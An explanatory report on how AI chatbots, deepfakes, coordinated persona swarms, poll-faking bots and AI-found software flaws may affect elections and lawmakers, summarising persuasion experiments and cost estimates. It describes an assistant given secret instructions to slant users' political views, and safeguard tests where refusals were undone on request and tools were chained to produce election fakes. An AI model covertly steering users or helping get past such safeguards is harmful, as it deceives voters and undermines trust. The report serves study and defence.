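Campaigns already have ways to change minds, so a chatbot adds to the risk only if it is more persuasive or costs less. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* reports two US experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, some participants talked to a chatbot about letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy. Both the chatbot and the video raised support by about 13 percentage points. The second experiment compared the chatbot with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and the chatbot was again no more persuasive.

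Newer models have since become more persuasive than the advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. On the same immigration policy, the models available in August 2025 raised support by 20.3 points on average, and an advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models raised support by 13.6 points and the advertisement by 5.9, but the 5.9 is an adjusted estimate from the earlier experiments, because a technical fault had replaced the advertisement with a blank page.

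Some of the improvement may come from longer conversations. The chatbots typically wrote about 280 words in the earlier comparison with advertisements and more than 600 in the later one.

In a second round in November 2025, the average effect also varied by model, from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The instruction to use facts and evidence, which had worked well in the UK, made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. A test that used only that instruction would have ranked GPT-5 near the bottom, when it could have ranked near the top.

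### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

A skilled person is a harder test for AI than an advertisement, because a person can reply. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people in the UK exchanged text messages with a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

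They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with people who had chatted about something non-political, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved it by 6.9 points, and the AI models moved it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers. In the main analysis of the experiments with debaters and members of the public, none of the 275 people was as persuasive as the average AI conversation.

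Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could check what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

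The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. This suggests that AI's advantage lies in how much it can say, and that sentence for sentence it argues no better than a well-prepared champion debater.

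In phone texts, where 294-word messages would be too long, an AI system might be only as persuasive as a coached champion debater. But a campaign could run a hundred thousand copies of a model, while it would struggle to hire a hundred such debaters. The experiments used only text, and people may be more persuasive in person, on the phone, or with voters they already know.

Participants were also poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

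### From opinions to actions

All these figures concern opinions about policies, and most voters hold firmer views about parties and well-known candidates than about college fees. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues studied something closer to a real electoral choice. They tested 12 models in the context of three elections and found that conversations could shift voters' preferences. They also compared the effects with those of political advertisements, but Chen and colleagues point out that the advertising figures came from earlier experiments with different participants, which makes the comparison less reliable. The study also measured the preferences people reported to researchers rather than their votes.

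Other experiments have measured what people do. In the petition experiments mentioned earlier, with 14,779 UK adults, Hackenburg and colleagues counted a signature only if the participant signed on a separate website with their name and email address. A conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the expert study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years.

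The petition results suggest that an election campaign might gain more by using chatbots to get its own supporters to the polls than by arguing with its opponents' supporters. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The approach that relied on facts about the issue was the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures. A developer that tested only for changes in opinion would not detect a chatbot's ability to mobilize existing supporters.

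Signing a petition takes a minute, though, and participants did it straight after the conversation, whereas voting takes longer and may happen weeks later. The secret ballot also prevents researchers from checking how anyone voted. In the US they could at least check turnout, because public records show who voted. A trial that did this would be more informative than another survey about policies.

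### What it costs to persuade one voter

The political scientist John Zaller divides persuasion into two steps. People first have to receive a message, meaning that they come across it and pay attention, and then they have to accept it. In the experiments above, researchers paid people to complete the first step. A campaign has to achieve both, so what it pays for each voter it persuades is

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share persuaded.

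*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* applies this to a conventional video advertisement. Campaign professionals estimate the price at about $50 per 1,000 showings, or $0.05 each. In the experiment, the human advocate's video still had an effect of about 5 points after five weeks, but participants had been told to pay close attention, and real viewers mostly don't. The paper therefore assumes that an advertisement would have only 1 percent of that effect outside the experiment, which is 0.05 points, or one viewer in 2,000. Dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives a cost of $100 per persuaded viewer.

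To find the equivalent cost for a chatbot, the researchers spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting users to chat, and 55 people wrote at least one message. With 5 cents of computing for each conversation, that came to $3.68 per person. Offering $1 for taking part lowered the cost to $2.64 per person, and recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, lowered it to $2.39. Dividing each figure by the same lasting effect of 5 points gives $74, $53 and $48.

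The larger effects found in 2026 would lower these costs. Chen and colleagues measured only the immediate effect, so any new calculation must assume how much of it lasts. If the same share lasts as in the earlier experiment (5 of 13 points), an immediate effect of 20.3 points shrinks to 7.8, and the advertisement's 13.5 points shrink to 5.2. The last column of the table is an illustrative calculation that combines these reduced effects with the old recruitment costs.

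| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Cost per persuaded voter, 2025 estimate | With the 2026 effects (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, people recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $31 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $34 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | $74 | $47 |
| Conventional video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $96 |

AI looks cheaper than advertising in every row, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that only 1 percent of an advertisement's effect would survive outside an experiment. The researchers had asked 12 experts for this figure and used the lowest answer, from a range of 1 to 60 percent with a median of 14. With the median, persuading a voter by advertisement would cost about $7, far less than by chatbot in any of these calculations. The researchers made no similar reduction for the conversations,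 although people who answered the Meta advertisement seemed less willing to engage than the paid participants. There are good reasons to expect small effects from real advertisements, since field studies usually find them. Still, the estimate shows only that chatbots could be cheaper, and a fairly small change in the assumptions would reverse the result.

Doing this on a large scale is also hard. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote two or more messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Showing the same people a conventional advertisement would produce 65,000 votes under the 1 percent assumption. A conversation is far more persuasive than an advertisement,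 but so few people accept the invitation that the totals are nearly equal.

### How long the effect lasts

Some of the effect outlasts the conversation. In the 2025 UK experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of it remained after a month. The US result was similar, with 5 of 13 points remaining after five weeks. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people who had talked with the AI models, debaters, canvassers and others five to ten months before. The AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People who had given more to charity after talking to an AI model were no longer noticeably more generous four and a half months later.

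An effect of 1.9 points after most of a year is more than many people would have expected from a 14-minute chat, but it is expensive for a campaign. If only 14 percent of the effect lasts until election day, as in that follow-up, the chatbot costs in the table's last column rise to between $84 and $129 per persuaded voter. The best time to use a persuasive chatbot is therefore shortly before the vote. Further conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has yet tested that.

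### Do lasting relationships persuade better than messages?

Long-term relationships with AI systems may be more important to study than single conversations. Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar argue that a lasting relationship is a better means of manipulation than any message. Someone who talks to the same AI system every day may come to trust it, and the system learns what that person cares about. Users also come back on their own, so a company that already has millions of them spends almost nothing to reach them, and the numerator of the cost formula is close to zero.

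The eight-week covert trial by Velez and colleagues is the closest existing test. Participants used the new assistant for four weeks before the trial began, and those who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. Participants' trust in the assistant rose slightly over those four weeks. The assistant's covert arguments then moved support for a basic income by about 1 point, compared with 21 points for a single open conversation.

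Part of the reason was that the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations. But even among people who heard the argument, the effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up. On this evidence, familiarity alone does not make an assistant much more persuasive.

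A smaller test within the same project, however, suggests that hidden bias can work when people spend a whole conversation on the subject. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinions shifted by nearly half as much as in the open conversation about basic income, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. In the main trial, the assistant had no reason to discuss basic income at any length.

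An AI companion, a chatbot that people use for friendship or emotional support, might find such reasons more easily. Its users talk about their worries and beliefs, and may not find it odd if it asks what they think about the news. Lazar and Cuéllar's argument is therefore more plausible for companions than for an assistant that plans holidays and fixes spreadsheets. The trial lasted three months, and even the most exposed third of participants averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, too few to test daily influence. The effect also appeared larger among people who trusted the assistant, though the difference could be due to chance. A trial with companions, lasting about a year and with much more frequent arguments, would be a better test.

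A company that tried this would risk its reputation. Participants rated the covert assistant as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it noticeably less during the trial. Stronger attempts at persuasion would make the bias easier to notice. Outsiders could also look for it by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers became more political. This check would be harder to run on an AI companion whose replies depend on months of private conversation.

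### Voters who ask a chatbot for advice

Some voters bring up politics with chatbots themselves. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8 percent of US adults said in October 2026 they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. The figure was 11 percent among people under 50 and 4 percent among older people, who usually vote at higher rates. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76 percent of those using chatbots for this purpose looked for candidates' positions, 71 percent checked something they had heard or read, and 40 percent wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for.

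That last group amounts to about 3 percent of all adults. If they all used one chatbot with a hidden preference, and it moved each of them as much as the open conversation about basic income did, support for its favoured candidate would rise by about 0.7 points among all adults. That is over three times the 0.2 points calculated earlier for a covert slant that reached one voter in five. The shift would probably be much smaller in practice, because these voters use several chatbots and people interested enough to ask about an election tend to have firmer opinions. But the calculation shows why a few people who ask for advice may matter more than many who hear a passing remark.

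Usage records suggest that such requests are a very small share of chatbot conversations. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. The two sets of figures are compatible, since a person may have hundreds of conversations in a year and ask only once how to vote.

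The number could grow quickly, because many people already ask chatbots for information. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten US adults used them to search for information in February 2026, and 13 percent used them for news.

Unintentional chatbot errors are a more immediate problem than secret campaigns. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates shortly before the November elections. In the Pew survey, 40 percent of those who used chatbots for election information asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. Wrong answers to these questions can make people lose their vote without changing their opinions. Election information therefore needs a minimum accuracy threshold, and making a model more persuasive would not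 bring it closer to meeting that threshold.

### Public distrust and campaigns' own chatbots

In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults, 63 percent said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for, and about 56 percent said they never used one to learn about politics. The survey asked about chatbots that people choose to consult, and people may be even less pleased to hear from one that contacts them.

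Disliking AI chatbots probably protects people from persuasion only by leading them to avoid the conversation. In the 2025 experiment on immigration, chatbots that said they were AI were as persuasive as those that claimed to be human. A law requiring campaigns to label their chatbots might therefore lead more people to ignore the message, but would be unlikely to make it less convincing to those who read it. Voters would still benefit from knowing whether they were talking to an AI.

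Hackenburg and colleagues note in the expert study that political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, as do covert influence operations. They cite a case study published by a company called Convos about a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. US campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, so they already have voters' phone numbers and are used to texting them.

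Texting could change the cost because a campaign would no longer have to buy an advertisement to find each person. Suppose each text costs 5 cents to send, one recipient in 100 has a proper conversation, and computing costs 5 cents per conversation. Each conversation then costs $5.05 in total. If the lasting effect is 7.8 points, a persuaded voter costs about $65. If only one recipient in 200 takes part, the cost is about $129. The cost falls below $100 once roughly one recipient in 155 has a conversation. Short texts would probably persuade less than the long replies in the experiments, so a campaign would likely need a larger share of recipients to take part. None of the experiments described here measured that share in a working campaign.

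If every campaign has such a chatbot, much of the advantage may cancel out, as the sceptics predict. But the companies that supply the models would gain some influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could tilt a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to them. A cheap, capable chatbot could also help a small charity or local group that could never afford canvassers.

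### Which persuasion thresholds AI has crossed

AI has clearly crossed the comparative threshold for text conversation. Models are more persuasive than campaign advertisements, professional canvassers and champion debaters, provided people read the models' messages. On the persuasion scale that OpenAI stopped using in 2025, this is well above "medium", which meant about as persuasive as an average person, but nothing in the experiments resembles the "country-wide change agent" of the next level.

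Whether AI has crossed the economic threshold is less certain. Chatbots may already win a vote for less than $100 among the few people who are easy to recruit, if people who change their opinion also change their vote. No one has shown that chatbots can do this for hundreds of thousands of voters. The main obstacle is still the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot.

The evidence that AI conversations change behaviour is limited to signatures and small donations. No trial has yet shown that an AI conversation changed whether or how someone voted. Ordinary assistants also appear not to have crossed the threshold for covert influence, at least with instructions as restrained as those in the eight-week trial. There is no comparable evidence either way for AI companions or for models trained specifically to persuade their own users over many months.

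## Do fabricated media, automated accounts and cyberattacks change elections?

Fabricated media, automated accounts and cyberattacks could matter even if persuasive chatbots never reach many voters, because they don't require voters to sit through a conversation. A fake recording can spread without one, false accounts can make an opinion look popular without defending it, and a hacker can break into a voter roll without getting anyone's attention. AI has already crossed some of the technical thresholds involved, but there is much less evidence that it has changed who won an election.

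### When a fake is good enough

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen. An obvious threshold is the point at which people cannot tell deepfakes from real media. Researchers can test this by showing volunteers equal numbers of real and fake clips. Volunteers who guess will get about half right, so a model crosses the threshold for that type of clip when volunteers score no better than 50 percent.

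A campaign can do damage with imperfect fakes. Voters often see clips on a phone, between other posts, and may not be looking for signs of AI. A fake phone call about a closed polling station only has to fool people for a few hours. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, also warns in Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) that voters may be influenced by an advertisement's false claims even if they know it is AI-made.

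Many people expected fakes to do serious damage in the 2024 US presidential election. It was supposed to be the "first AI election", as The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls, and experts warned of a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. The tools were available. In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) found that leading image generators produced election disinformation in 41 percent of its tests. Someone had already used automated calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice to try to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*.

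Less AI-generated media appeared in the 2024 elections than predicted. Simon and Altay concluded that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI that year, and the Wesleyan Media Project detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the campaigns. The New Hampshire calls were an attempt to keep people at home, but that doesn't show that the calls worked. To find out, researchers would have to compare turnout among people who received a call with turnout among similar people who did not.

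### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Two years later, AI advertising was common. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by early September, up from 33 in May. Spending on them rose from about $20 million to just under $80 million over the same period. By 11 October, the count had reached 220 advertisements and spending had reached $137 million. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a total from the journalism institute Poynter that was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

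Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 88 percent of the spending up to October. Ridout attributes this to the party's more favourable view of AI. Both parties could buy the same tools, so the imbalance is weak evidence against the idea that rivals quickly copy one another, at least within a single election.

More than 70 percent of the videos in the October count carried no notice that they contained AI, and no federal rule requires one. The true share is probably higher, because the Wesleyan researchers find AI advertisements partly by searching for such notices and so are more likely to miss undisclosed ones. They also follow news reports and look for visual signs of AI, and say their totals are certainly too low.

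The spending totals combine very different uses of AI. Some campaigns used AI to generate footage of a handshake instead of buying stock footage, which deceives hardly anyone about anything important. In the Texas Senate race, an advertisement for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender.

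They also provide little evidence about votes. At the price of $50 per 1,000 showings used earlier, $187 million would buy about 3.7 billion showings, but campaigns would probably have spent much of that money on ordinary advertisements if AI hadn't existed. A capability threshold depends on whether an AI advertisement wins more votes than the one it replaced, or costs so much less that a campaign can run more of them. A campaign could find out by running each version in randomly chosen districts and comparing the results, but the published counts contain no such comparison.

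### Tests of election safeguards

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested what people without a campaign budget could make with AI. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, described the test in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Testers first posed as sympathisers with election conspiracy theories and asked six chatbots about rigged machines, mass voter fraud and similar claims. Every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning, but many got details wrong.

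The testers then asked the chatbots for a hundred prompts that other AI tools could turn into fake evidence. Most refused, but Grok wrote the prompts, and in an early run its output included a note that election disinformation was not on its list of forbidden activities. When the testers fed these prompts to image, audio and video generators, every tool produced at least some convincing fakes. They included a picture of someone pushing a pile of ballots into a drop box, an official-looking federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on people registering voters.

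Some tools partly refused requests, but in ways users could easily undo. Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) reports that one version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a mark showing it was fictional. A faster version removed the mark on request. A tool from the video company Runway replaced the ballots in a tampering scene with ordinary mail, and Google's Gemini put the ballots back.

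That last example shows a problem for developers who test one model at a time. Runway's tool might pass because it never produced the incriminating picture, and Gemini might pass because it only edited a picture someone else supplied, but an attacker can use both. A useful test would measure what a person can make with all the public tools together, which no single company is well placed to do.

Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the tests on six image generators in October and found real progress at only one company, despite public attention. ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta's tool made a fake executive order on postal voting, with some garbled text, after refusing to make it in April. These results can't be compared directly with the 41 percent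 from 2024 because the two organisations used different prompts and models.

The tests measured what the tools would produce. The testers judged for themselves how convincing the images were and did not show them to a sample of voters. The tests still show that safeguards do not keep realistic election fakes out of ordinary users' hands. *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) also reports that people can easily bypass the safeguards. AI companies signed an agreement before the 2024 election to limit the technology's harm to elections, but Norden says the agreement's website seems to have disappeared and that there has been no recent reporting on whether the companies are keeping their promises.

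### When people dismiss real evidence as fake

Better fakes also help politicians deny things that are true. Suppose 100 damaging recordings of candidates are circulating, 95 real and 5 fake. A voter who can't tell them apart has good reason to believe any one of them, because it has a 95 percent chance of being real. If 90 more fakes appear, that chance falls to 50 percent, and a candidate who appears in a real recording can plausibly claim it is fake.

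Knowing that fakes are common can be enough to make voters doubt what they see, even if no individual fake fools anyone. Ridout describes the temptation to say "I don't know what to believe anymore", which makes it hard to vote on the basis of facts. A test of how many people believe a particular deepfake would miss this harm, and its results might even look better as suspicion grows, because fewer people would believe the deepfake.

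Chatbots are unreliable at detecting fake images. When the Brennan Center's testers showed them the fakes, most got the answer wrong, sometimes about images they had made themselves. Some credited an AI image to a real photographer or matched it to an invented event. A Californian law that took effect in August 2026 requires companies to attach hidden labels to the images their tools generate. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots don't look for these labels. Gemini did read them, and it became more accurate and more cautious. The law does not require companies to make their labels readable by other companies' tools.

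Even a perfect labelling system could prove that an image is fake but not that an unlabelled image is real, because a forger can use a tool that doesn't add labels or take a screenshot that leaves the hidden data behind. Someone defending a real recording against claims that it is fake needs evidence from the moment of recording, such as the original file, footage from other cameras or witnesses. A journalist covering a public rally will usually have these, while a junior official who secretly records a bribe may have only one file.

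### How an AI swarm would differ from older bots

False accounts can mislead voters about what other voters think. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to share it, so many false accounts could sway voters by making an opinion look popular. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., 2025) describes groups of AI agents that secretly coordinate while posing as separate people. According to the paper, older botnets repeated one script. Platforms could catch them by looking for accounts whose activity was too similar to be a coincidence.

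Suppose a company wants a town to reject a new tram line in a referendum. It sets up 30 AI personas in local online groups, including a retired nurse and a shopkeeper. Each agent keeps a record of its persona's life story and past conversations, so if the nurse mentions a bad knee in March, she still has it in June. The agents try different arguments in different groups and, within minutes, share the ones that get replies. The personas use different slang, post at different hours and may disagree about other issues, such as parking, while all opposing the tram.

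If 20 real residents join the discussion and 12 support the tram, supporters have a 60 percent majority. With the 30 personas added, 38 of the 50 apparent participants, or 76 percent, oppose it. A real resident may reasonably treat these as the separate judgements of 38 neighbours, although 30 of them come from one source. Schroeder and colleagues point out that groups often judge better than individuals only because their members make up their minds independently.

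In 2016 a Russian organisation, the Internet Research Agency, ran false accounts on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that costly human labour, blunt messages and slow learning limited such past operations. They expect AI-run operations to work better because AI can overcome all three limits.

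That explanation is only partly convincing. AI makes personas easy to create, but they don't automatically reach the other 99 percent of users. A swarm would have to join groups where undecided people already talk and keep their attention. Schroeder and colleagues think agents could do this by mapping social networks and choosing the most receptive communities. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it changes how people vote.

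Researchers can answer part of the question with simulations, by building an artificial social network, releasing a swarm into it and seeing whether a platform's detectors catch it. Schroeder and colleagues recommend doing this before each election, but their paper reports no results from such simulations. The simulated citizens would also be software, so a change in their opinions would be weak evidence about real voters. Developers can directly test a model's ability to carry out attacks. Anthropic's election tests include models running influence campaigns by themselves, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*.

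A reasonable ceiling threshold would combine scale, time and evasion. For example, one person can keep 1,000 personas active for three months while the platform's detectors flag them no more often than they flag real users. The comparison with real users matters because every detector makes mistakes. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of a million genuine accounts mislabels 10,000 of them as fake. Schroeder and colleagues expect campaigners to exploit such errors by calling their real opponents bots.

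Requiring proof that a person is behind each account would make swarms more expensive, but it could exclude the millions of people who have no formal identity documents. Operators could still hijack or buy accounts that have passed the check.

### What foreign operations have done so far

The operations that companies have disclosed look more like small teams using AI to write quickly than like swarms of automated accounts. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. They had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write the stories. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies influence operations, said the stories seemed so authentic that legitimate outlets published them.

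This approach solves the problem of getting attention better than a thousand new accounts would, because a local newspaper already has readers who trust it. It needed only a model that could write a competent 600-word news story and a believable author biography, and models crossed that threshold years ago. A phone call from the editor to the supposed reporter might have been a better defence than any test of the model, though voice cloning makes such calls less reliable.

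Disclosures like this one show that a government attempted an operation. They rarely show how many people read the material, and almost never whether it changed what they thought. They are also a biased sample, because companies report the operations they catch on their own systems, and a careful operator can avoid detection by running an open model privately. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, fairly describes the reports from technology firms and independent monitors as a glimpse of how foreign adversaries are changing tactics.

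Romania's 2024 presidential election remains the clearest case of a foreign operation involving AI that altered the course of an election. The operation had this effect because a court annulled the election in response, and no one has separated AI's contribution from that of the other digital tools. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may welcome discovery, because news of the manipulation also creates confusion.

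### AI respondents in opinion polls

AI can also pose as a survey respondent without being detected, as the political scientist Sean Westwood showed in a 2025 experiment. Many polls now recruit people online and pay them a small sum for each survey, so anyone who can automate the answers has a financial reason to do so, and possibly a political one.

A close poll is easy to distort. Suppose 1,000 real people respond, with 480 preferring candidate A and 520 preferring candidate B. Adding 41 AI respondents who all choose A would put A ahead by 521 to 520, although they would make up only about 4 percent of the sample. This takes almost no effort compared with persuading 41 voters, and it works even if no one pays attention.

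A false poll could influence donors, volunteers and journalists, who use polls to decide which races are worth their time, though it doesn't alter any ballots. I would worry more about the days after the vote. If false polls show candidate A leading for weeks and A then loses, A's supporters may find a claim of fraud easier to believe.

People who use AI to answer surveys just for the money could also distort polls unintentionally. Their answers would reflect the language model's tendencies, which pollsters might mistake for a trend in public opinion. Westwood's experiment shows that AI can pass as a human respondent, but it did not measure how many respondents in real polls are AI.

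A good defence for pollsters is to choose people at random from a list of addresses and invite them by post, because an AI system can't volunteer for an invitation-only survey. But this costs more and takes longer than an online panel, so campaigns and newspapers that want a new poll every few days may keep using online panels despite their vulnerability. Fake letters and comments to government create a similar problem for officials who want to know what the public thinks.

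### What AI-found software flaws mean for elections

The number of software flaws that people find with AI rose sharply in 2026. This helps defenders as well as attackers, since a supplier that learns of a flaw first can fix it. For an election office, much depends on how quickly it installs the fix. On average,

known flaws left open = flaws found per year × years taken to fix each one.

Suppose researchers find 12 serious flaws a year in the software a county uses, and the county takes a month to fix each one. It will have about one open flaw at any time. If researchers find 36 a year instead, it will have about three, unless it cuts the repair time to ten days. Many offices would struggle to do that, because voting equipment often needs new testing and approval after a change, and officials are reluctant to alter anything in the last weeks before a vote.

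What an intruder could achieve depends on the system.

| System | Possible attack | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Voter roll | Deleting voters or changing their addresses, so that polling staff turn them away | Backup copies, and provisional ballots that officials check later |
| Results website | Showing false totals on election night | The official count, which does not depend on the website |
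| Voting equipment | Recording or adding up votes wrongly | Keeping machines off the internet; paper ballots and audits |

Voter rolls and results websites are easier to attack than voting machines because officials and the public need to reach them through a network. An attack on voting machines would be more serious, but it usually requires physical access to the machines or a way into the computers that prepare them for each election.

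OpenAI's "high" cyber threshold refers to attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and some county election offices are less well defended than that. A model could therefore endanger elections before it crossed the company's threshold. After Russian attempts to get into US election systems in 2016, the federal cybersecurity agency offered local officials training, free services and warnings about threats. Norden says much of this help has disappeared since early 2025, and that many officials would no longer accept it if it returned because they do not trust the federal government. States have replaced part of the lost help.

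There appears to be no public case in which investigators have traced a break-in at an election system to AI. This is mildly reassuring, but such a link would be hard to establish. Investigators can often work out which flaw an intruder used, but the flaw looks the same whether a person or a model discovered it.

### What paper ballots can and cannot protect

Hackers cannot remotely change a paper record of a vote. Ten or fifteen years ago, many American voting systems kept no paper record. According to Hendrix's interview with Norden, virtually every part of the country except Louisiana now keeps one, and officials audit these records to check the machines.

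A small audit can detect a large fraud. Suppose hacked machines report that a candidate won by 510,000 votes to 490,000 when the opponent actually won. The machines must have switched at least 10,000 votes, or 1 percent of the total. If auditors draw 300 paper ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record of it, the chance that they miss every switched vote is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If they find a mismatch, they can check more ballots and, if necessary, count them all by hand. These odds are the same for an attacker with a far more capable AI system, provided that the paper ballots are genuine and officials have kept them safe.

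The audit protects only the count. It can't restore the vote of someone who went home because the voter roll no longer listed their name, or who believed a fake call about the polling place, and it can't make people accept the result. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that election officials' main concerns about AI are inaccurate election content and losing public trust, which they consider their most valuable asset.

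False claims about fraud already harm the people who run elections. In the Brennan Center's regular surveys, about 30 percent of election officials say they have been threatened, abused or harassed because of their work. Officials who have to arrange security for their staff have less time to check the voter roll and install software fixes. Much of the harassment began before AI fakes were common, so AI is not the main cause.

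## Can AI overload, influence or outwit lawmakers?

AI makes letters, petitions and comments on proposed rules weaker evidence of what people care about, because it removes most of the effort of writing them. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner raise this problem in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* gives 50 examples of tasks that AI makes easier, including letters to officials, public comments, petitions and testimony at hearings.

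Suppose a bill affects 10,000 constituents, 300 of whom care about it deeply. If writing a letter takes an hour, half of the 300 write, and so does one in a thousand of the others. The legislator gets about 160 letters, 94 percent of them from people who care deeply. If a chatbot cuts the time to a minute, 240 of the 300 write, but so do a tenth of the others. The legislator now gets 1,210 letters, only 20 percent of them from people who care deeply.

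Making letters easier to write also has a benefit. An hour of formal writing is a bigger obstacle for someone with two jobs or limited English than for a retired lawyer, so the number of letters officials received used to reflect people's free time and education as well as their concern. The harm comes when officials still treat each letter as if it took an hour to write, or when letters are sent in the names of people who had no part in them.

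### Would a legislator notice?

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether US state legislators would answer AI-written emails as often as human-written ones. They used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released more than two years before ChatGPT. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters to write new ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators. They compared reply rates because they reasoned that a busy office would not answer an obviously robotic message.

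Legislators replied to the AI letters only about 2 percentage points less often than to the students' letters. On gun control and health care, the reply rates were nearly identical. On education, the AI letters had a slightly higher reply rate, though the difference could be due to chance. On the other three issues, their reply rate was lower, but only by about 4 points.

A reply suggests that the office found the letter credible, but not that the letter changed anyone's vote. Each legislator received only four or five emails, so the experiment did not test what happens when thousands arrive. Some of GPT-3's letters contained obvious mistakes, such as one from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father. Others included no details about the district. Current models seldom contradict themselves this way, and anyone can tell a chatbot to mention a local school, so the gap that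 Kreps and Kriner measured has very likely narrowed.

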